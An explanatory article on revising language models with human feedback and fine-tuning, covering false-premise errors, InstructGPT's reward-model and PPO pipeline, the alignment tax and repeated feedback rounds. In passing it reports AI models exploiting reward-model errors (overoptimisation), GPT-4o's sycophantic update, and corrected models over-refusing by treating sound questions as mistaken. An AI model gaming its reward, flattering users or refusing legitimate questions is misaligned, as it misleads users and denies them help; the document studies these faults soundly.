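# Revising language models through repeated human feedback and fine-tuning

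## What it means to revise a trained model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Developers set the weights by running the model on an enormous body of text and adjusting them when it predicts wrongly. This stage, called pretraining, is slow and expensive, so developers don't repeat it to fix one bad answer. Revising a trained model means changing its behaviour after pretraining, starting from the weights it already has.

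To revise a trained model, a developer usually collects people's judgments of its answers, trains it further on them, releases the new version and repeats the process. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made from GPT-3 with the help of paid workers who wrote and ranked answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and change what it reads before it answers, for example by rewording an instruction or adding a stored note about an earlier mistake.

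### A fault to correct

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The reply listed several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It included a caveat that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them, but it did not correct the false premise that there is a reason to eat socks. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurred. They suspected that it occurred because the training data contained few prompts with false premises, and they suggested having people look for such prompts and add them to the data.

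Missing knowledge does not seem to explain this kind of error well. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked four large models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. One answered that they are smaller, another that they are the same size, and the other two that they are bigger. Yet all four answered correctly when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. A smaller model, MACAW, got the direct question wrong too, so ignorance may explain some cases. But the four large models had the fact available, and the first question failed to bring it out. If this is right, the correction has to change how a model responds to a question whose premise conflicts with facts it can already supply, and does not have to teach it anything about tigers.

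The fault persists in models newer than those of 2022. Arena, a platform that compares language models, reports results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsense questions phrased in the real terminology of fields such as law, medicine and finance. Across 88 configurations of models available in early 2026, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, but it was also one of the three models that graded the answers, so its exact score warrants some caution. Size does not explain the spread, since DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion weights, pushed back 13% of the time. Arena concludes that the ability to push back is trainable. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because a ranking of finished models does not isolate what their developers did differently.

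*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, found that the model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions. The model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and judged that about 13% rested on a false premise. The sample is small, and the rate may well be higher in medicine or law. Still, the result means that most questions deserve a direct answer, and a correction that makes the model treat every question as suspect would do more harm than the original fault of accepting false premises.

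### Into the weights or into the input

One way to correct a model is to change its weights. Fine-tuning does this by training an existing model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer supplies a question and the answer the model should have given, and an algorithm adjusts each weight to make that answer slightly more likely. This process repeats over the whole set. The examples are no longer needed after training, because their effect is now part of the model and applies to every user.

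Hu and colleagues fine-tuned MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights, on pairs of questions. One question in each pair had a false premise, and the other was a minimally edited version with a true one. The model objected to 8.7% of the false-premise questions before fine-tuning and 81.3% after training on 256 pairs. It also began to flag ordinary science questions as tricky. It had flagged none before training, but now flagged about 24% on average, though the figure varied a good deal between runs. Mixing a few ordinary questions into the training data reduced these false alarms to 1.8%, but it also reduced the share of false premises the model caught to 72.1%.

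The other place to make a correction is the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. The prompt includes the user's question and often other text, such as earlier messages, retrieved documents, or a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a product's operator puts before every conversation. All of it has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Someone has to supply a correction made this way in every new conversation, or the old behaviour returns.

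Corrections in the input rely on in-context learning, in which a model uses examples or notes in its prompt with no change to its weights. Hu and colleagues tried this as well. Without examples, one version of GPT-3 called almost every question tricky, including the sound ones. With four pairs of examples in its prompt, it sorted 75.8% of questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The fine-tuned MACAW reached 79.2% with 256 pairs and 87.1% with the full training set of 1,187. GPT-3 came surprisingly close to MACAW's 256-pair score with only four pairs, but it is a far larger model, and two other large models tested the same way, OPT-66B and Jurassic-1, did little better than guessing.

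Parametric revision changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights (also called parameters), usually by fine-tuning. Non-parametric revision keeps the weights fixed and changes the model's behaviour by changing its input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight ways of updating a model, makes much the same distinction.

A correction is parametric if it is stored in trained weights, regardless of the effort needed to produce it. A LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed, therefore counts as parametric. A system prompt counts as non-parametric, even if a program used data and computing time to rewrite it repeatedly and test each draft against example questions.

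Wang and colleagues corrected the false-premise fault in both places, and their results give reason for caution about each. They used questions about cancer, half of them sound and half based on a myth. The percentages below count only responses that got top marks, which required fully correcting a false premise or plainly answering a sound question. The models answered without retrieved documents.

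| Model and correction | False premise fully corrected | Sound question answered plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | 29% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt optimised on false-premise questions only | 97% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt optimised on both kinds | 50% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 62% | 0% |

The fine-tuned model told everyone who asked a sound question about cancer that the question was mistaken. The training data explains this error, so it is not evidence against fine-tuning itself. The cancer dataset had no example answers for its sound questions, so the researchers took their sound examples from a general science dataset. Every cancer question the model trained on therefore had a false premise, and the rule "object whenever cancer comes up" fit all of those examples.

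A different dataset, drawn from a Reddit forum, had proper examples of both kinds. On that dataset, the fine-tuned model answered 92% of sound questions plainly, but it fully corrected only 13% of false premises, down from 20% before any training. The training had removed the overreaction, but also the benefit. Because the two models differ in size and quality, the table can't be used to compare prompts with fine-tuning. It does show that feedback on failures alone can lead a model to treat every question as suspect, whether the correction is made through prompts or fine-tuning.

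### Rounds

One correction is seldom enough, because the revised model makes new mistakes. Developers therefore work in rounds, each of which consists of collecting feedback on the current model, training the model on that feedback, and releasing or adopting the result. The next round starts from the new model and requires feedback on its answers, because feedback on the old model's answers may no longer apply to anything the new one does.

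According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, in roughly the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each update involved new training. An update begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

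People cannot grade every answer a language model produces in training, so developers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers. The reward model can then give any new answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In April 2025, one of these updates made GPT-4o markedly too eager to please, and OpenAI corrected both the system prompt and the model. Late on a Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

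### Whose feedback it is

In practice, three groups of people contribute different things to a revision, although "human feedback" and "user feedback" are often treated as synonyms.

Labelers are people paid to write or compare model outputs. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 labelers as contractors, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

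Users also contribute by supplying prompts. Most of the requests in InstructGPT's training data came from OpenAI customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told them that the company might train on their data. These customers determined what the model practised on but had no say in which answers counted as good. Labelers read each request, guessed what the customer wanted and judged the answers accordingly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could be wrong.

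User feedback here means signals from people using a product, such as ratings, accepted or rejected suggestions, and follow-up messages. A familiar example is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Training for the April 2025 update used those ratings as an additional reward signal.

The false-premise fault shows why it matters to distinguish users from labelers. Someone who sincerely asks a question based on a myth about cancer believes the myth, so they are unlikely to notice that the answer should have challenged it, and may even prefer an answer that accepts it. OpenAI found that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. A labeler with instructions, time and enough medical knowledge has a better chance of catching the error. But users can better judge whether an answer helped with their task, because only they know what the task was.

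### Two claims about retraining

In *Revision Transformers*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) made an early and clear case for leaving a model's weights unchanged. Their system stores users' corrections as text outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. They had moral questions in mind, such as whether one should travel by plane. Answers to these differ between people and cultures and change over the years, so a model fine-tuned on one group's answers will at best suit that group, and only for a while.

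On parametric revision, they argue that retraining a large model is so expensive that it is "infeasible in a continual learning setting", where corrections keep arriving, and that it cannot be tailored to individuals. They grant that adapters and similar methods, which train only a small number of weights, are less expensive, but say these methods still learn from examples and so need a large dataset and a careful search for the right training settings.

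Friedrich and colleagues also describe a line of work that revises a model through "iterative user interaction with fine-tuning", citing the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. The description fits that paper only loosely. Users wrote prompts, while labelers judged the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting comparisons and training can be repeated continuously, but most of their comparisons came from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The paper is good evidence on what fine-tuning with human feedback costs and how much data it takes, but much weaker evidence on users correcting a model over many rounds.

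Whether fine-tuning costs too much depends on who is revising the model, how often, and how many versions they need. A company that owns the weights and already retrains every few months is in a different position from a person who wants an assistant to respect their views on flying but has neither the weights nor the hardware. Frequency and personalisation are also separate demands, since updating one shared model every day is a different problem from updating a million private versions once. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* still calls full fine-tuning often too expensive for frequent adaptation, but notes that methods such as LoRA restrict the update to a small subset of weights.

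The 256 pairs that transformed MACAW's handling of false premises count against the strongest form of the data claim but do not refute it. The model also needed ordinary questions to stop it objecting to everything, and mishandling false premises is one fairly uniform fault, which may take fewer examples to correct than a complicated set of moral opinions. Whether 256 pairs is "large" also depends on who collects them. A laboratory can commission that many question pairs without much trouble, but hardly anyone would write them to correct their own assistant.

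## One round of human feedback and fine-tuning in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same steps to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on answers that people had written, trained a reward model on people's rankings of several answers, and then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as the standard early recipe, though leading laboratories now use many more stages and much more data, and publish less about their methods. The InstructGPT paper gives its dataset sizes, formulas and most of its settings, so a reader can trace how labelers' judgments affect the model's weights.

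### Choosing and instructing the labelers

The roughly 40 contractors came through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text in examples that the researchers had already marked, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote replies to a few delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with their flags and rankings about 75% of the time and averaged 6 out of 7 for writing. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers admit that the final choice was subjective.

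A test like this favours people who judge answers as OpenAI's researchers do, but it probably didn't inflate the 73% rate at which labelers agreed with one another. A second group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed with one another 77% of the time.

Labelers were instructed to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about. One hand-picked example shows a drawback of the training rule. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the original GPT-3 replied with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave practical tips.

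The evaluation instructions also called for answers that refute false premises, for example when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A model can learn this rule only from training requests to which it applies, and the researchers suspected that their data contained very few.

### Getting the prompts

The researchers wanted to train on the kinds of requests customers make, but customers seldom gave GPT-3 instructions. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so people wrote openings for it to continue. Someone who wanted names for a baby boy might type a numbered list with two names filled in and the third left blank.

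Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, chosen for variety. Others paired an instruction with several worked examples. A third group was based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which customers' software calls its models. OpenAI trained a first model on this material using supervised fine-tuning alone and released it in January 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground did write instructions, and those became the main source of prompts.

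The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. They used each customer's prompts for either training or testing, never both, so that a model could not do well on the test by training on the same customer's requests. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. About 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. At least 96% were in English.

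| Training dataset | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers supplied only 11% of the almost 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The set contained fewer separate ideas than prompts, because when a labeler wrote one instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several training prompts from it by showing different selections of the examples.

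### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the labeler's answer. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$
-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),
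$$

where $\pi(y_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's next token after the request and the earlier part of the answer. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with 90% adds 0.11. This is the same loss as in pretraining, but Lambert notes that developers usually leave the request out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer requests and not to write them.

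Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models on labelers' demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting labelers' wording on prompts outside the training set, which is normally a sign to stop training. But their answers kept improving, according to both labelers' ratings and the reward model's scores. This can happen because a request has many good answers, and a model can write one that differs from the labeler's. The researchers therefore used reward-model scores to choose among their supervised models.

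Imitation gives the model one acceptable answer to each request, without showing what would have been better or which plausible answer to avoid. Rankings supply this information, which the model can't get from more passes over the same examples.

### The reward model

For each prompt, a labeler rated four to nine answers on a scale of 1 to 7 and then ranked them, with ties allowed. Most answers came from the supervised models. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking is an efficient way to collect judgments because reading about twice as many answers yields six times as many pairs. The 33,000 prompts produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

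The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces a single score for a request and its answer, instead of probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion weights for all three sizes of InstructGPT. Training was sometimes unstable for reward models with 175 billion weights, and using one would have required much more computation in the next step.

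Labelers gave an order, so the data contains no correct score for any answer. The loss for a single ranking works with differences between scores instead:

$$
L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(a,\,b)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, a) - r_\theta(x, b)\big)
$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward model's weights, and $r_\theta(x, a)$ is the score it gives to answer $a$ on request $x$. The sum runs over every pair of answers in the ranking, where $a$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $b$ is the other one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference in their scores into the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $a$. Dividing by $\binom{K}{2}$ keeps a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the rankings.

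Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the first answer about 73% of the time. If the labeler chooses the first answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeler chooses the second, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31. In both cases training raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other, but the gradient with respect to the scores is almost three times as large when the labeler chooses the second answer.

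The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The researchers fixed the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged 0.

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, training repeatedly returned to the same answers, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one ranking together. The model then had to process each answer only once, and it predicted new comparisons much more accurately.

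To test whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular labelers, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose other choices had been in the training data and 50% for random guessing. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model seems to predict a labeler's choices roughly as well as another labeler would, although the two figures may not come from the same pairs. If so, much of the remaining error is disagreement between people, which a single score per answer cannot represent.

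### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and is trained using the reward model's scores. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here, an action is a complete answer. The policy receives one prompt, writes one answer and gets one score, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

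The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second model, the value function, starts as a copy of the reward model and estimates the score to expect. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer scores above this estimate and less likely if it scores below. One lucky answer could distort the policy badly, so PPO limits each update. InstructGPT's settings remove any further benefit from changing a token's probability once it has moved about 20% from its value when the policy wrote the answer.

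Training covered 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt. No labeler read these answers during training. The reward model extends 33,000 human rankings to a far larger number of cases, and its mistakes extend just as far. If it gives high scores to some feature that labelers don't value, the policy will produce more and more of that feature. This is overoptimisation, and Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it with a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The full quantity that training maximises is

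$$
J(\phi) = E_{x,\,y}\big[r_\theta(x, y) - \beta\, d(x, y)\big] + \gamma\, E_{z}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big], \qquad \text{where } d(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}
$$

The policy's weights are $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$ to request $x$. $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the supervised model that the policy started from, whose weights stay fixed. $E$ means an average, and the first one runs over customers' prompts and the current policy's answers to them. The reward model's score $r_\theta$ is the same as before, with $\theta$ now fixed too. The penalty depends on $d$, the policy's departure from the supervised model on a given answer, and $\beta$, set at 0.02, controls the penalty's strength.

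The fraction inside the logarithm is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before reinforcement learning. If each token in a 100-token answer has become 1.65 times as likely, the logarithm is about 0.5 per token and about 50 for the whole answer. Multiplying by 0.02 gives a penalty of 1 point, which is enough to cancel the better answer's lead in the example above. An answer that has become less likely has a negative logarithm, which slightly raises its score, but the average logarithm over all the policy's answers cannot fall below zero. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it gives the KL penalty its name.

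Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at either 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Without a penalty, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, while a very large penalty leaves it hardly able to learn from the rankings.

The last term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to $z$, a passage from the text OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, just as pretraining did. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8. The researchers used eight of these passages for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. They call the version with this term PPO-ptx and the version without it PPO. "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

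### What the labelers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, so on these customers' requests, a round of human feedback improved the answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

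GPT-3's prompts hadn't specified that it should follow instructions, so for a fairer comparison, the researchers put a short introduction with examples before each request. Two of them competed to write it, each spending an hour with GPT-3, and they chose the text that earned the highest reward-model score. Labelers then preferred GPT-3 to InstructGPT in about 29% of comparisons, up from 15%. The contest was brief and used a model from 2020, so it can't establish how much a carefully developed prompt would have narrowed the gap.

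InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the request, labelers found made-up facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The results on toxic language were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive, which is consistent with a model that had mainly learned to follow instructions.

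The labelers who did the main evaluation had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, which makes a good result less surprising. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the second, unscreened group, who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT was also preferred on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favoured the older model.

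The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did slightly worse than the model trained on almost 13,000 demonstrations, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to each of them nearly four times out of five. Academic collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted the model to write something or come up with ideas.

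The feedback may have introduced at least one fault. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that there was no way to predict it accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters. Labelers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference, which PPO then amplified.

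### The alignment tax

The first version of InstructGPT was better at customers' tasks but worse at several others. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, meaning ability that a developer gives up to make a model behave as people want. OpenAI warns in its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that people are less likely to adopt a better-behaved model if it is worse at tasks they care about.

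The table shows four tests on which the 175-billion-weight model's scores fell. DROP and SQuADv2 consist of questions about a passage, scored by how much the answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a description. Translations are scored by their overlap with a reference translation. All scores run from 0 to 100. "With examples" means the prompt included solved cases before the question.

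| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

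Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the losses when the prompt contained examples, and HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's. Labelers liked models trained with and without this text about equally, so adding it did little harm to quality on customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues describe the remaining regressions as minimal, which is fair for most of the table but hard to reconcile with DROP without examples, where the score fell by half and barely recovered. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole drop, because a model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored only 15.8.

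Part of that loss may come from format. Even when it is right, a model that has learned to reply in full sentences will match a two-word reference answer less closely. PPO-ptx came back to within two points of GPT-3 when the prompt included a few solved examples, which supports this explanation and suggests that the model had kept the ability.

A stronger KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy, did not restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply reduced the reward. The researchers tested it on the smallest model, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its normal value and using GPT-3 itself as the reference model. The penalty probably failed to restore performance because it compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. It does not directly penalize changes in how the policy translates French or reads a passage about census figures, while the pretraining text covers a much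 wider range of writing.

Mixing in pretraining data slowed the decline in benchmark scores but did not always prevent it. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long with the pretraining term in place, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of a particular set of paid labelers following instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and they decline to call this alignment with human values. In an anonymous survey with 19 responses, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

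The customers who supplied the training prompts were also a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees. A customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use the customer's product. One of the paper's examples is a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. Labelers could not notice such conflicts because they saw each request without knowing where the answer would appear.

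The data collection also hid disagreement among labelers. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so if two labelers would have chosen differently, the reward model usually learned one choice as the right answer. Averaging several labels per comparison would still be wrong for some purposes. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of text that mainly affects a minority group, whose judgments may deserve more weight. They suggest training models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but don't test the idea.

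The two tests with new labelers show that the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But one test used labelers from the same two vendors as the original team, and the other divided the original team into five groups, so people unlike these labelers could still judge the answers differently.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compares the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of people in US surveys. Some of the models had only been pretrained, and others, including OpenAI's successors to GPT-3, had also been adjusted with human feedback. This comparison can reveal a gap between a model and the American public that a panel of contractors would not. It is less useful for finding the cause of the gap, because the models also differ in size, data and training method, and few of InstructGPT's labelers seem to have been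 American.

### How many rounds there were

InstructGPT's development included a loop, in which OpenAI trained later models on requests that customers had sent to an early supervised version. OpenAI collected only the requests this way, not customers' judgments of the responses.

A full round also needs judgments of the current model's answers. The procedure allows developers to collect rankings of the newest policy's answers and repeat the reward-model and PPO steps with them. Some of the comparisons were of answers from models already trained with PPO, so Ouyang and colleagues must have gone back to the labelers at least once. But they don't report how many times they did so, how many comparisons each pass added, or whether the later passes helped. The 85% preference over GPT-3 therefore reflects the whole procedure, and most of it could have come from a single pass.

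OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, but according to a footnote in its announcement, the deployed versions were trained on the same feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". Many people missed this. The forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that its author had spent months discussing odd behaviour in one of these models, text-davinci-002, as an effect of RLHF before learning that OpenAI had not trained it with RLHF.

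OpenAI had used a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on labeler-written answers and on model-written answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7. It discards model-written answers with lower ratings, so the model never learns how a poor answer differs from a good one. FeedME is much simpler to run because it needs no reward model or PPO.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003, the first model in this line to use PPO with a reward model, on 28 November 2022. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares it with text-davinci-002. The newer model was much better at sorting restaurant and shop reviews without examples, but slightly worse when the prompt contained four examples, at 87.2% against 91.6%. It was also far better at writing rhyming verse. Its answers were about 65% longer, and its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, against 23 for the older model.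 Scale supplied the human feedback for the new model and sells the software it used for the comparison, so it had an interest in a good result. OpenAI may also have changed more than the training method between the two models. Still, the extra length fits a known weakness of reward models, a bias towards long answers, which Lambert lists among the common problems of RLHF.

FeedME may have involved more repetition than the procedure in the paper. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, said that the answers labelers rated highly came from "a mix of previously trained models". Each new model could therefore learn from the best answers of several older ones. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the number of cycles.

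## Running further rounds

InstructGPT's reward model learned mostly from answers by supervised models, so its scores can become less reliable as PPO changes the policy. Another round updates the reward model with labelers' judgments of the new policy's answers.

### How a reward model goes out of date

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed the problem without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score highly on one reward model and tracked its score on the other. The two scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the higher score. The policy had begun to exploit errors that the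 other reward model didn't share. The test may well understate the problem, because two models trained on the same kind of data can have many errors in common.

Better answers are also harder to tell apart. A later reward model, trained on all of Anthropic's comparisons, predicted labelers' choices 74% of the time on answers from the earliest model, but only 67% on answers from policies trained with RLHF. The lower figure matters more because those are the answers the next policy will start improving on.

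New labels help only if they contain information the model lacks. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Anthropic asked labelers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two replies. The reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Early policies scored at the very top of the range in the harmlessness data, and they recommended therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have fixed this. The team partly corrected it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and recommended that labelers choose the best reply in future.

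*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a formula for how much repetition could gain. Let $D$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, a measure of how far training has moved it. In a single round, true quality roughly follows $D(A - B\log D)$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants fitted to experiments. It rises at first and eventually falls. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $D/k$, and each begins with a fresh reward model, the total is

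$$
R_k(D) = k \cdot \frac{D}{k}\left(A - B\log\frac{D}{k}\right) = D\,(A - B\log D + B\log k).
$$

Repetition therefore adds $BD\log k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight. The formula assumes that $A$ and $B$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds, and it can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. Repetition doesn't change $A$, so it doesn't reduce the errors that $A$ covers, such as the tendency of the highest-scoring answers to score well partly by luck.

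### From continuous collection to batches

The earliest of these programmes updated the reward model most often. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers chose the best of four outputs. In the online version, they kept judging the current policy's outputs while PPO was running, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting afresh on all the labels collected so far. In the offline version, they judged only the original model's outputs.

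With 60,000 labels for each kind of summary, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) On the two style tasks, with 5,000 labels each, online collection made no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks need very little data. A policy that only has to change its tone may also stay closer to answers the reward model already scores well.

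Continuous collection also caused problems. The summarising policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, yet labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin. The researchers suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. The researchers had trouble noticing this in time, because a careless labeler's choices could influence the reward model before quality checks caught them. The software was also hard to debug, because a fault in collection, reward-model training or policy training broke the entire run.

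Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should collect labels in batches. They would train the reward model on one batch, keep that model fixed while training the policy, and only then ask for judgments of the new policy's outputs. The delay gives developers time to check the labels.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this arrangement for a second project on Reddit posts. They gathered 64,832 comparisons in large batches and retrained their models on everything collected so far. Labelers compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and several other sources. The labelers' choices now matched the researchers' 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

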